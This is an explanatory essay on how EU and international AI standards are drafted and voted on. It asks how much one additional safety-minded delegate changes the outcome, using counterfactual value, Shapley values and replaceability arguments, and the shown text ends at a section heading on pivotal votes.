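# The counterfactual value of one additional safety-minded delegate in AI standards drafting

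## How AI standards are drafted and what a delegate does

Technical standards for artificial intelligence set requirements, test methods and vocabulary for the people who build, sell or check AI systems. Committees of experts write them, and national standards bodies vote on the results. Some of these standards carry legal weight in the European Union, because a company that follows them can more easily show that its product complies with the AI Act, the 2024 regulation that governs AI systems according to the risks they pose. People who worry about serious harm from AI therefore have a reason to join the committees. The counterfactual value of one more such person is the difference their joining makes to the expected outcome. A "delegate" here is anyone who takes part in drafting, and a "safety-minded" delegate is one whose main reason for taking part is to prevent serious harm from AI rather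 than to serve an employer's commercial interest.

### What a standard is, and when it matters in law

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*). Drafters also class each clause as normative, meaning users must satisfy it, or informative, meaning it is background. Changing one word can therefore determine whether a company following the standard has to run a test.

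Most standards have no special legal status. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the request of the European Commission to support an EU law. It gains legal force when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Providers that follow it then have a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities and courts presume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's public guidance describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since an authority that doubts a provider's compliance has to disprove it. An annex matches clauses of the standard to articles of the law, and if the standard covers an article only in part, the presumption for that article is also partial.

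Companies can ignore the standards and work directly from the law (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2023). They then have to defend their own reading of it, and the AI Act leaves much open to interpretation. For example, Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk until what remains is "judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who should judge this or how. A standard could fill that gap with risk estimation techniques, checklists of known hazards, or rules on when to consult the people affected.

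AI standards are less likely than food safety standards to set numerical limits. Food safety experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million because they have long experience with the product. Pouget and colleagues doubt that AI drafters can do anything similar, because the Act covers so many kinds of system with such a short record. Bisconti and Galisai add that an error rate tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, so they recommend that general standards prescribe processes and evidence and leave thresholds to each sector. The draft on risk management follows this approach. It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, according to *AI Risk Management*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. A delegate who proposed a numerical limit would therefore be asking for something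 outside the draft's scope.

### The two committees

The main European venue for drafting AI standards is JTC 21, a joint committee set up in June 2021 by CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations recognised in EU law. Working groups do the drafting. Working Group 1 advises on strategy. Working Group 2 covers risk management, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking a system against the rules). Working Group 3 covers bias and datasets, Working Group 4 covers logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and Working Group 5 covers cybersecurity. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development as of July 2026. In spring 2025, 195 people were eligible for a survey of the committee's participants, a small number for the reach of its work.

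The global standards organisations ISO and IEC jointly run the international counterpart, SC 42. In July 2026, it had 44 published standards and 48 in development. An SC 42 standard has no legal effect under the AI Act by itself, but agreements between the European and international bodies allow CEN and CENELEC to adopt it in full or refer to it. European committees prefer to do so where they can. The European and international bodies are developing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on logging events in AI systems, in parallel, with the international side leading. It may eventually support the Act's record-keeping article.

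Work in SC 42 does not always reach EU law. The European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, was unsuitable for the Act's article on quality management, although it had looked like a candidate. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, the Commission explained that the standard's concept of risk and overall objective differed from those of the Act. JTC 21 wrote a new standard instead. A delegate to SC 42 therefore cannot be sure in advance which projects will be used in EU law.

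An SC 42 project begins with a ballot on a new work item proposal. Experts then prepare a working draft, and national bodies comment on a committee draft. The national bodies later vote on a Draft International Standard and sometimes on a final draft before publication.

### Getting in, and who pays

Most experts enter through a national standards body. They join its mirror committee on AI, which decides the country's comments and votes, and usually pay a participation fee. The national body can then nominate them to JTC 21 or one of its working groups. ANEC, the European association that represents consumers in standardisation, notes in its guide for newcomers that the national route can also give access to international work. Luxembourg's mirror committee, for example, has 28 national delegates and follows both JTC 21 and SC 42. Membership of CEN and CENELEC extends beyond the EU to the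 United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Iceland, Turkey, Serbia and North Macedonia, so a British expert can take this route too.

A delegate can also take part through a recognised stakeholder organisation instead of a national body. EU law gives four of these organisations a special position: ANEC for consumers, the trade union confederation ETUC, ECOS for the environment and Small Business Standards (SBS) for small firms. ANEC can place a representative on any CEN-CENELEC committee or working group, and it briefs its experts through its own working group, which outsiders can join. Other organisations can apply for partner or liaison status, which lets them attend meetings, read working documents and submit text, mostly as non-voting observers.

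Someone who only wants to comment needs none of this. According to slides on JTC 21 published by the Council of the EU, each complete draft goes through a public consultation that the national bodies manage and that is open to all interested parties.

CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts for their time, and by default nobody reimburses their travel, so an employer, a client, a grant or the experts themselves must cover the expense. StandICT, an EU-backed fellowship programme, has given more than €7 million to over 900 experts across all digital standards. That is roughly €8,000 each, which would not replace a salary. The EU budget also gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 for all their standards work, not just AI. Private foundations provide some funding too. The European AI & Society Fund, for example, paid for an ANEC task force of nine consumer experts from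 eight countries. A safety-minded person without a supportive employer will probably need this kind of funding first.

### From request to citation

A harmonised standard starts with a standardisation request, which the Commission drafts in consultation with the standards bodies and others. CEN and CENELEC can refuse a request but usually accept, even when they doubt the deadline. The Commission adopted its first AI request in May 2023 and replaced it in June 2025 with one that refers to the final Act. The new request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity.

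Working groups then write the draft, which can move on only if the experts agree unanimously or, failing that, reach consensus. Commission officials observe and advise but do not draft; seven had registered with JTC 21 when the Commission answered the Ombudsman. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft in progress and found problems with the level of detail, the scope of individual documents and how the documents fitted together.

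Outsiders see little of this stage. Confidentiality rules stop experts from disclosing working drafts or ongoing discussions, and the code of conduct tells them not to reveal who else took part. Even on the committee's internal platform, the only affiliation shown for each expert is the national body that appointed them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns on lobbying, complained about the secrecy, and on 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman sided with more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The secrecy makes it hard to estimate what one delegate achieves, because no public record links a clause to the person who proposed it.

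The complete draft next goes to enquiry, where national bodies collect comments and vote. The working group answers the comments, which often contradict one another, and revises the text. If the vote goes very badly, the group may have to rewrite the draft and send it to a second enquiry. The group may also drop material that is too controversial, which gets the document approved but leaves it covering less of the law.

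In the formal vote, the national bodies accept or reject the revised text, and their comments should propose only minor edits. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set out a temporary exception for AI. If the enquiry result is positive, the committee skips the formal vote, publishes the standard, and holds the enquiry comments for the next version. Under this exception, a delegate who wants to change the first edition has to be in the working group before the enquiry.

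CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard, and their members must adopt it unchanged as a national standard. The standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Before citing it, the Commission checks that the text meets its request and the Act. It hires consultants to do this for many laws, but for the AI Act it has kept the work in-house, using a checklist that covers, among other things, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce the tests. If the text falls short, the Commission can reconsider writing its own "common specifications". Even after citation, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

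### Who does what

Commenting experts are the largest group in the process. They read drafts, propose replacement wording and argue for it in working group meetings. They speak as individuals, and under the code of conduct they are asked to work for the benefit of Europe as a whole, even when their employer would prefer otherwise. They help form the consensus but have no vote of their own.

National delegates speak for a country in the full committee, which makes the key decisions about projects. They present a position that their country's mirror committee has agreed. The national body, not the delegate, casts the country's vote on a draft. The same person may well serve as both an expert and a delegate in one week, and has more freedom as an expert.

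Each project also has an editor or project leader, who maintains the draft and proposes an answer to every comment. The convenor chairs the working group, plans its meetings and judges when it has reached consensus. These posts are open to organisations other than large companies. SBS convenes Working Group 2, which writes the risk management and quality management standards, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness.

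### A month in the working groups

ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) gives a calendar for January 2026 that illustrates the routine. In December, experts in Working Group 4 had received a revised draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, with the editor's answers to their comments. They had until 4 January to file reconsideration requests (requests for the group to discuss a comment again), and the group met on 7 and 9 January to go through them. The deadline for the companion draft on accuracy and robustness was 27 January, with meetings on 28 and 30 January. On 13 January, an editor circulated proposed answers to comments on a standard for the skills of AI ethicists, with further deadlines on 5 and 10 February and a meeting on 12 February.

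Anyone who also followed Working Group 3 could attend a three-day workshop in Delft on bias and datasets. Mirror committees had to settle their comments and votes on the quality management draft by the end of the month. A five-day meeting on that draft took place in London in March, and the whole committee held a three-day online plenary the following week.

Work had sped up that winter, so January was probably busier than most months. Still, the pattern favours people who can read a long technical document within days, write precise alternative wording and attend meetings at short notice. That is much easier for someone whose employer counts it as part of the job than for a volunteer working in the evenings.

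### Where the AI Act standards stand

One requested standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems for AI providers, has completed the whole process. Its enquiry closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too little support, both by number of countries in favour and by their population, so it could not skip the formal vote. After the London meeting the revised text went to that vote, which closed on 11 June according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the standard. CEN and CENELEC approved it that month and announced its publication on 30 July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert records its citation in the Official Journal on 14 October. The standard took less than nine months to go from the close of the enquiry to legal effect, which is quick for this system.

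CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline for the other standards, and then the extended deadline of August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, lists every standard except EN 18286 as still in development and gives the delay as one reason legislators postponed the Act's high-risk rules. The table combines the Luxembourg list of July 2026 with the ETUC newsletter and later notices; "prEN" marks a draft.

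| Document | Subject | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public drafts dated June and October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent to national bodies for enquiry |
| prEN 18229-2 and -3 | Transparency; human oversight | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias; datasets | Due at the Commission by 15 June 2026, before enquiry; in development in July |
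| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development, July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Event logging | European enquiry closed February 2026; in development in July |

The risk management draft probably matters most to a safety-minded delegate, and it has progressed since the Luxembourg list appeared. DIN lists an English public draft dated June 2026 and a German and English edition dated October, which suggests an enquiry in the second half of the year. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* includes a notice submitting that draft to members for enquiry. In February, the first part of the series still combined logging, transparency and human oversight, and the second covered accuracy and robustness. By July, the Luxembourg list had separate parts for logging, transparency and oversight, and accuracy and robustness were no longer among its main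 entries.

All of these documents concern high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, education or law enforcement. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standard for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and AI agents. It points developers of these models to a voluntary Code of Practice, which cannot give a presumption of conformity.

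## Counterfactual value and replaceability: what would happen without the extra delegate

Around 200 people already take part in JTC 21. Some of what a newcomer would propose will occur to one of them anyway, and some of it would otherwise never reach a draft. Counterfactual value counts only what would otherwise be lost:

counterfactual value = E[outcome | the person joins] − E[outcome | the same person stays away]

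E is the expectation, the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The term after the minus sign covers the case where the committee continues without the extra delegate. In that case, another expert may raise the missing point, the editor may repair the clause, or the Commission may send the draft back.

### The difference a person makes and their share of the credit

A delegate's total contribution is everything their accepted proposals achieve, whether or not someone else would have made them. The average contribution is the committee's total achievement divided by its number of members. A delegate's share of credit is the part of a joint result assigned to them under some rule of fairness. All three can differ widely from the delegate's counterfactual value.

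Suppose Anna, Bram and Chiara belong to the same working group. Each has noticed that a draft lacks a clause requiring providers to repeat their safety tests after a major update, and each will propose it unless someone else does so first. One proposal is enough for the group to accept it. If Anna stays at home, Bram or Chiara proposes the clause, so Anna's counterfactual value is zero, and the same reasoning applies to Bram and Chiara. Their counterfactual values add up to zero, even if we give the clause a value of 1 and there would be no clause if all three were absent.

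The Shapley value, a rule for dividing credit that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953, gives each of them a third. Imagine the three joining the group one after another, in each of the six possible orders, and credit each person with what their arrival adds. Anna comes first in two of the six orders, and there she adds 1. In the other four the group already has someone who will propose the clause, so she adds nothing. Her average is 2/6, or one third. For any number of people, the rule is:

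Shapley value of i = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of people, S is any group that person i could join (including an empty one), |S| is its size and v(S) is what that group would achieve by itself. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Changing who can secure the clause changes the measures in different ways:

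| Who can secure the clause | Anna's counterfactual value | Sum of the three counterfactual values | Anna's Shapley value | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Anna or Bram, but not Chiara | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Only Anna | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Only all three together | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The average contribution is the same in every row, so it cannot help Anna decide. The counterfactual values add up to anything from 0 to 3 for a clause worth 1. This mismatch is the main complaint in Nuño Sempere's *Shapley values* (2019), an essay for the effective altruism community. Sempere defines counterfactual impact as the value of the world with an agent minus its value without that agent, and argues that this measure gives paradoxical results when several people share in an outcome. Shapley values always add up to the value of the joint result,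 so three organisations cannot each claim full credit for the same clause. They also give interchangeable people equal credit and give none to someone who adds nothing, such as Chiara in the second row.

The rule is hard to apply to a real committee. With 195 participants, the sum for one person covers more than 10^58 possible groups, so anyone using the rule would have to approximate the sum.

### Which measure suits a career choice

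A funder dividing credit for a finished standard has good reason to use Shapley values. Someone deciding how to spend the next year needs to know what will change if they attend, which is the counterfactual value. Suppose Anna, Bram and Chiara each have other work available that is worth 0.2. Each has a Shapley value of one third, which is more than 0.2, so if all three decide by Shapley value, they all stay and together produce 1. If they talk to one another first, one stays to propose the clause and two leave for their other work, and together they produce 1.4.

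Counterfactual reasoning can also go wrong here if each delegate assumes that the others will stay. If all three decide at the same time that they are replaceable, they all leave, the clause is lost and the total falls to 0.6. Anna can avoid this mistake by asking Bram and Chiara what they plan to do or, if she cannot ask, by estimating how likely they are to leave. If she thinks each has an even chance of leaving, independently of the other, there is a one in four chance that neither will be there to propose the clause. Her counterfactual value is then 0.25 rather than zero, which is enough to keep her in the committee.

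The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed the same problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. A fifth person is ready to help. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and single-handedly save ten other people. Dividing the credit equally gives each of the four 25 lives, so staying looks better than saving ten. Parfit concluded that the rescuer should go, because the fifth person will take their place and 110 people will live instead of 100.

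Parfit thought that replaceable people can still be responsible for what they do. He also considered two people who shoot a third at the same moment, each with a fatal shot. Neither makes a difference alone, but together they kill someone, and Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. He applied the same reasoning to benefits. On this view, Anna, Bram and Chiara cannot all excuse themselves by pointing to the other two, and they should make sure that one of them stays.

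Careers advisers have argued about how often a replacement really exists. The charity 80,000 Hours made replaceability one of its key ideas when it began. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations seems to save 100 lives, but if that person had not taken the job, another surgeon probably would have, so the true impact is smaller. The charity's *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) still called this a good argument but gave it less weight, mainly because employers often cannot find a suitable substitute for a skilled job, so the role stays empty. An unpaid expert post that involves reading long technical documents is more likely to stay empty than a surgeon's job.

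Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, accepts counterfactual reasoning in general but calls the replaceability consideration "highly suspect". Kuhn was writing about earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Some people defended taking harmful jobs for this purpose by arguing that somebody else would do them anyway. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied under the essay that people do misuse the argument in this way, but that the charity had never endorsed it. 80,000 Hours lists ignoring direct harm as a common error. The equivalent error in standards work would be to help a client weaken a clause because another consultant would have taken the fee.

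A replacement who loses a job to someone else also goes on to do something. The essay *counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* makes this point about jobs with several good applicants: whoever takes the job frees the others, and one of them may fill a post that would have stayed empty. The full effect of taking a contested post is therefore:

(newcomer's results in the post − runner-up's results in the post) + (what the runner-up achieves elsewhere because of losing it)

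If the runner-up shares the new delegate's aims, most of the benefit may come from the extra work done elsewhere, but if they would have used the post to weaken a standard, most of it comes from denying them the post.

### A formula for one delegate

A delegate changes a standard through particular pieces of text, so the value of joining is a sum over the changes they would propose:

counterfactual value = Σ over changes of (n × a × s × e)

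- n is the chance that nobody else would propose an equivalent change in time.
- a is the chance that the working group adopts the change once the delegate proposes it.
- s is the chance that an adopted change survives to the final text, through the enquiry, any formal vote and the Commission's assessment.
- e is the effect on safety if the change survives, meaning the reduction in expected serious harm compared with the wording that would otherwise stand there.

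Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so s is the probability that a change survives once the group has adopted it. The effect can be negative. For example, a badly designed test might use up engineers' time that would have gone into a better one.

"Change" here includes stopping someone from deleting a good requirement, in which case n is the chance that nobody else would have objected. It also includes speaking up for another person's proposal, and a is then the amount by which the delegate's support raises the chance of adoption. If someone else would have proposed a weaker version of a clause, only the improvement over that version counts.

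Adding up the value of each change works only if their effects don't overlap. Two clauses that catch the same failure are worth less than the sum of their separate effects, because either would have caught it alone. The formula also leaves out the opportunity cost, which is what the delegate would have achieved in other work, and this has to be subtracted afterwards.

The value of n depends heavily on the subject. The Commission may catch some omissions on its own. It reviewed the working draft on cybersecurity and found it needed a series of improvements before it could become a harmonised standard. ETUC reported in December 2025 that the drafting team had then begun a comprehensive rewrite. The Commission also promised to assess every requested standard before its enquiry. If a delegate spots a plain mismatch between a draft and the Act, officials will probably find it too.

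The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a draft standard that meets the law. So if two test methods would both satisfy the Act, but one is much better at finding dangerous failures, the experts in the working group choose between them. Without the extra delegate, whether anyone argues for the better method depends on who else is in the group.

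Sometimes nobody else raises an objection. In *Bias baked in*, Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation into who writes the AI Act standards, an unnamed expert active in both SC 42 and JTC 21 describes how the international standards came to use an unsuitable definition of risk, one that would have let a company weigh measures that protect people's rights against its own opportunity and profit. According to the expert, nobody in SC 42 challenged the definition until it came up in JTC 21 as part of a legal framework. An objector in SC 42 would have had an n close to 1 for years. One more objector in JTC 21 would have added little, because others had seen the problem by then. This is one person's recollection, but the Commission also rejected the international approach to risk, so the problem with the definition is well attested.

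### Free seats and scarce posts

A new delegate seldom displaces anyone in a working group, because national bodies usually nominate new experts alongside the ones they already have. Their AI committees range from 28 delegates in Luxembourg to 89 members in the United Kingdom. Replaceability is therefore hardly a problem when a delegate joins, but it becomes one later, when the delegate makes a proposal that someone else would have made.

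Meeting time is much scarcer. JTC 21's calendar, presented in November 2025, set strict time limits on each phase of comment resolution. At about that time, the risk management experts were working through more than 400 reconsideration requests. A newcomer who files thirty weak requests takes time from stronger ones, including those from other safety-minded delegates, and could leave the draft worse than if they had stayed away.

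Editors' posts are scarce because each document has only one or a few, so whoever takes one displaces somebody. The value of a safety-minded editor therefore depends on the likely runner-up, who will often work for a large company. In a progress chart that JTC 21's chair published in autumn 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory found seven ISO/IEC standards with a named editor. Six of the seven editors represented companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. A safety-minded editor who takes the place of a company's nominee may change a good deal. Displacing another safety-minded expert matters little, except that it frees that expert for other work.

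Posts can also lack a ready candidate. An ETUC newsletter reported that JTC 21 had to relaunch the editorial team for its conformity assessment standard in late 2025 and that the datasets standard needed more contributions. Working Group 2 had put aside material for a catalogue of AI risks to finish the main risk management text sooner, and planned to return to the catalogue in 2026. A delegate who took on this neglected work would have been much harder to replace than one who wrote another comment on risk management.

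### Who already takes part

The value of n also depends on who else is present, and the published accounts conflict. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for variants of "JTC21" around the end of 2024 and added people whom others had named in posts or event profiles. It found 143 people, of whom 54 represented corporations and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks (16 per cent) and 13 from civil society (9 per cent). The other 29 fell outside the categories it reported.

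In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (8 January 2025), the European Commission acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of participants, but defended this as useful because standards are highly technical. It also said that more than 200 experts had registered and that it had no official figures on their backgrounds.

Two months later, JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched a survey about the interests people represented, their experience, the time they gave and their familiarity with the AI Act. The committee received 146 responses from 195 eligible participants. The European Commission then replied to the European Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness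 and accountability* (2026) dates this reply to 12 February 2026.

Some of the disagreement may come from how each side classifies consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultancies with business because they do not have to declare who pays them. Companies alone, without the 24 consultants, account for only 38 per cent of its sample. The Commission's list has a category for independents, which a self-employed consultant could reasonably choose. The Commission also counts public authorities towards its majority, whereas Corporate Europe Observatory gave no separate figure for them.

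Missing people could account for the rest. ETUC warns that the survey may not be representative. More than half of the 146 respondents means at least 74 people, but they would be only 38 per cent of the committee if all 49 non-respondents worked for companies. The LinkedIn search has the same weakness. If the committee had 200 members and all 57 people the search missed came from outside business, companies and consultancies would make up 39 per cent. These are extreme cases, but they show that neither count is enough to establish who has the majority.

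The national mirror committees look more one-sided. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch committees. Civil society held 4 per cent of the places on the French committee and two of the 89 on the British one. Its sources said that large technology companies are almost the only participants in SC 42, but no recent figures exist to check this claim.

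Head counts are a poor guide to who does the drafting. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Large firms can also appear in several delegations at once. One expert recalled hearing much the same opinion from people from seven countries, and later realised they all had the same line manager. The task group's data on time commitments would be more useful here than its data on affiliations, and publishing both would help settle the argument. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the decision that closed the inquiry, found no maladministration and noted the Commission's efforts to involve civil society.

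Not all company experts oppose strict rules. DEKRA, a German testing and certification firm, has two known representatives, and because it sells tests, it has a commercial reason to want testable requirements. People like these will propose some of the changes that a safety-minded delegate would. They are less likely to propose measures that cost providers money without creating business for anyone.

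### The safety-minded people already there

SaferAI, a French non-profit that models the risks of advanced AI, holds the most significant posts of any organisation with this focus. Its standardisation lead, James Gealy, is co-project leader of the European risk management standard, according to the AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. In SC 42 he edits ISO/IEC 42119-8, a document on benchmarking and red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its failures) for large language models. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), the notice for a podcast recorded in May, adds that he leads a new preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. Other SaferAI staff or associates may work with him. SaferAI's representatives attended the November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen as members of national delegations.

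One person therefore holds three leading roles across the two committees. If many qualified safety-minded experts were available, several people would probably share these roles. Gealy's background suggests why such experts are scarce. According to the OECD's *James Gealy*, he spent fifteen years in the American and European space industries, where he trained satellite operators and helped test and launch supply craft for the International Space Station. Few people who worry about advanced AI have managed risk in an industry that has used written procedures for so long.

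AI Standards Lab, a small research non-profit, addresses the shortage by preparing catalogues of AI risks and safeguards that committee members can turn into draft clauses. The catalogues let existing delegates propose more in the hours they have. They also make each new delegate slightly more replaceable, since anyone in the group can use the same text.

A larger set of organisations works on harm to consumers, workers, children and people facing discrimination. ANEC has experts in all the working groups and recently supplied a co-chair for the inclusiveness task group that ETUC leads. The children's rights group 5Rights, the network of equality bodies Equinet, and Algorithm Audit are also active, and ForHumanity attended in Copenhagen. ECOS mostly monitors the work. Many of these delegates are safety-minded in the sense used here. A newcomer will find far more capable people already working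 on discrimination in hiring software than on how to estimate the probability of rare, severe failures.

### The first delegate and the tenth

The chance that nobody else would raise an omission a delegate notices, n, can fall quickly as safety-minded delegates are added. Suppose that each has a 20 per cent chance of noticing any given omission, independently of the others. Counting only safety-minded delegates, n is 1 for the first, because no one else is there to raise the omission. With a second delegate, n falls to 80 per cent, and with a tenth it is 0.8 to the ninth power, or 13 per cent. The 20 per cent figure is illustrative, not estimated from data.

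Real delegates do not notice gaps independently. Ten people who have read the same papers on AI risk will tend to see the same gaps, so the tenth may add even less than the model implies. But a tenth delegate with different expertise, such as in the statistics of testing or in auditing hospitals, could find omissions that the other nine could not have noticed.

Extra delegates also help proposals pass, because working groups act by consensus and an isolated expert can look like an outlier even when right. Some proposals resemble the last row of the table above, where the clause needs all three supporters and losing any one of them would lose the clause. For a controversial clause, the second or third delegate may therefore be worth more than the first. The tenth is unlikely to be, unless the other side has also brought many people.

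Which working groups the delegates join matters as much as how many delegates there are, because few people can follow all five groups closely. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting feedback while attending meetings is a full-time job. A tenth safety-minded delegate can still be the first in the datasets group if the other nine concentrate on risk management.

A delegate's counterfactual value also depends on the country. The Copenhagen plenary drew participants from 22 European countries, while CEN and CENELEC have members in 34, so a dozen countries apparently sent nobody. In such a country, or in one whose mirror committee contains only company experts, a newcomer may be the first person to argue for safety when the committee settles its comments and its vote. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for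 many years, said that large technology firms place people in several national committees so that an issue is decided before it reaches the European level. Safety-minded delegates could also spread out across national committees, although a small country's committee may offer a newcomer less help and fewer colleagues to learn from.

### Whether money or people run short

Commission officials told the Copenhagen plenary that a shortage of technical expertise had largely caused the delays. That fits with the call for contributions on datasets and with one person at SaferAI holding multiple posts. Around 200 people had registered for the plenary, so the committee has enough members, but too few of them can write testable requirements, know the procedure and have the time to stay involved.

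New delegates take a long time to learn the procedure. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents, while some company experts had twenty years of practice. AFNOR, the French standards body, has been using EU money to develop training for current and prospective JTC 21 members. If the training shortens the learning period, the supply of useful delegates should grow faster than recruitment alone would allow. Departures also do more harm than they seem to, because an experienced civil society delegate's successor may need most of a year to become equally useful.

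Money is an obstacle for individuals, but several sources of funding exist. Besides the grants to ANEC and ETUC, the EU gives an average of €1.65 million a year to SBS and €833,000 to ECOS for all kinds of standards work. The European Commission has also offered grants for recruiting outside experts from civil society, academia and small firms. Even so, the recognised stakeholder organisations list the length of the process, the cost of taking part, and a lack of awareness and skills among their main difficulties.

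On this evidence, capable and willing experts are scarcer than grants, though salaried time is also in short supply. This is a rough judgement, because no funder publishes how many good applicants it turns away. The scarcity of grants matters for replaceability because applicants can compete for funding even when seats are open. If an expert wins a fellowship that another safety-minded applicant would have used, the expert's counterfactual value is only the difference between what the two would contribute. This does not apply when the expert's employer pays or the expert brings in a new donor, since no other applicant loses funding.

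## How votes are weighted and how often one delegate could change a ballot

An expert with a seat, a salary and a good proposal still has no vote on the finished draft. National bodies cast the votes, one per country. To change a ballot, a delegate has to change the position of their mirror committee, and the country's vote then has to be pivotal, meaning that it changes the result given how everyone else votes:

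chance of changing a ballot = chance of turning the mirror committee × chance that the country's vote is pivotal

### How a country decides

A national body can approve a draft, reject it or abstain. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a guidance page for national bodies, asks that their votes reflect the balance of opinion among industry, authorities and civil society in their country. National bodies must justify every rejection. If the mirror committee cannot reach consensus, or nobody in the country has the expertise, CEN expects the national body to abstain.

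CEN defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests", which gives a determined minority some power. A delegate who speaks for a consumer or worker organisation might meet that description and turn a yes vote into an abstention, even without enough support for a no vote. An expert with no organisation behind them would find this harder.

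### The European approval rules

Many older accounts say that a European standard needs 71 per cent of weighted votes. Under that rule, a draft on how to assess whether products can be repaired failed its enquiry with 54 per cent of the votes and 55 per cent of the weighted votes, according to ECOS's *Further delays for the iconic prEN 45554 standard on reparability*. The 71 per cent threshold still exists, but only in CENELEC, the electrotechnical body. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) set two different tests for CEN, and a draft must pass both:

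- at least 55 per cent of the countries voting are in favour;
- the countries in favour have at least 65 per cent of the combined population of all the countries voting.

Abstentions don't count in either test. JTC 21 belongs to both CEN and CENELEC, and each of its projects follows the rules of whichever organisation leads it. According to its cover, the quality management draft, prEN 18286, was submitted to CEN members, so CEN's tests applied. A simple majority of JTC 21 can move a project to the other organisation, which changes a small country's voting weight considerably. Among members from the European Economic Area (EEA), Luxembourg has 0.15 per cent of the weight in CEN and 1.2 per cent in CENELEC, while Germany has 18 per cent in CEN and 9 per cent in CENELEC.

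The regulations also distinguish ordinary standards from those the Commission has requested. Of CEN's 34 members, 29 are in the EEA: the 27 EU countries, Norway and Iceland.

| Result of the two counts | Ordinary standard | Standard requested by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| All members approve, EEA members approve | Adopted | Adopted |
| All members reject, EEA members approve | Adopted | Adopted |
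| All members approve, EEA members reject | Adopted | Pending |
| All members reject, EEA members reject | Rejected | Rejected |

If a final vote is pending, the technical board, which oversees the standards programme, seeks consensus. If the board fails, the EEA members decide by a weighted vote. CEN introduced this double count to comply with a 2022 EU regulation, according to its *Voting policy*. In practice, the EEA countries decide whether to adopt the standards requested for the AI Act. A British delegate can draft and comment on these standards like any other delegate, but the British vote can at most leave a rejected draft pending.

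If all 29 EEA members vote, approval takes at least 16 countries with at least 296.5 million of the 456.2 million inhabitants. Opponents can therefore block a draft with 14 countries, or with fewer if those countries have more than 159.7 million people in total. Germany and France, with 152.0 million, cannot quite block a draft alone but can with Austria. The 14 smallest countries can also block a draft, although they have only 43 million people.

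The *Calculator for votes on standards*, an online tool from the German occupational safety commission KAN, lets anyone enter countries' votes and see how changing them would affect the result.

### The international rule

In SC 42 every participating country has one vote, so Luxembourg counts as much as China or the United States. A draft international standard needs approval from at least 75 per cent of the member bodies that cast a vote, according to ISO (2026). The ISO/IEC Directives, the procedural rules for both organisations, also require approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote. The final draft must meet the same thresholds.

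A draft fails if more than a quarter of the voting countries vote against it. In a ballot of 40 countries, that means at least 11 votes against.

### How often one country is pivotal

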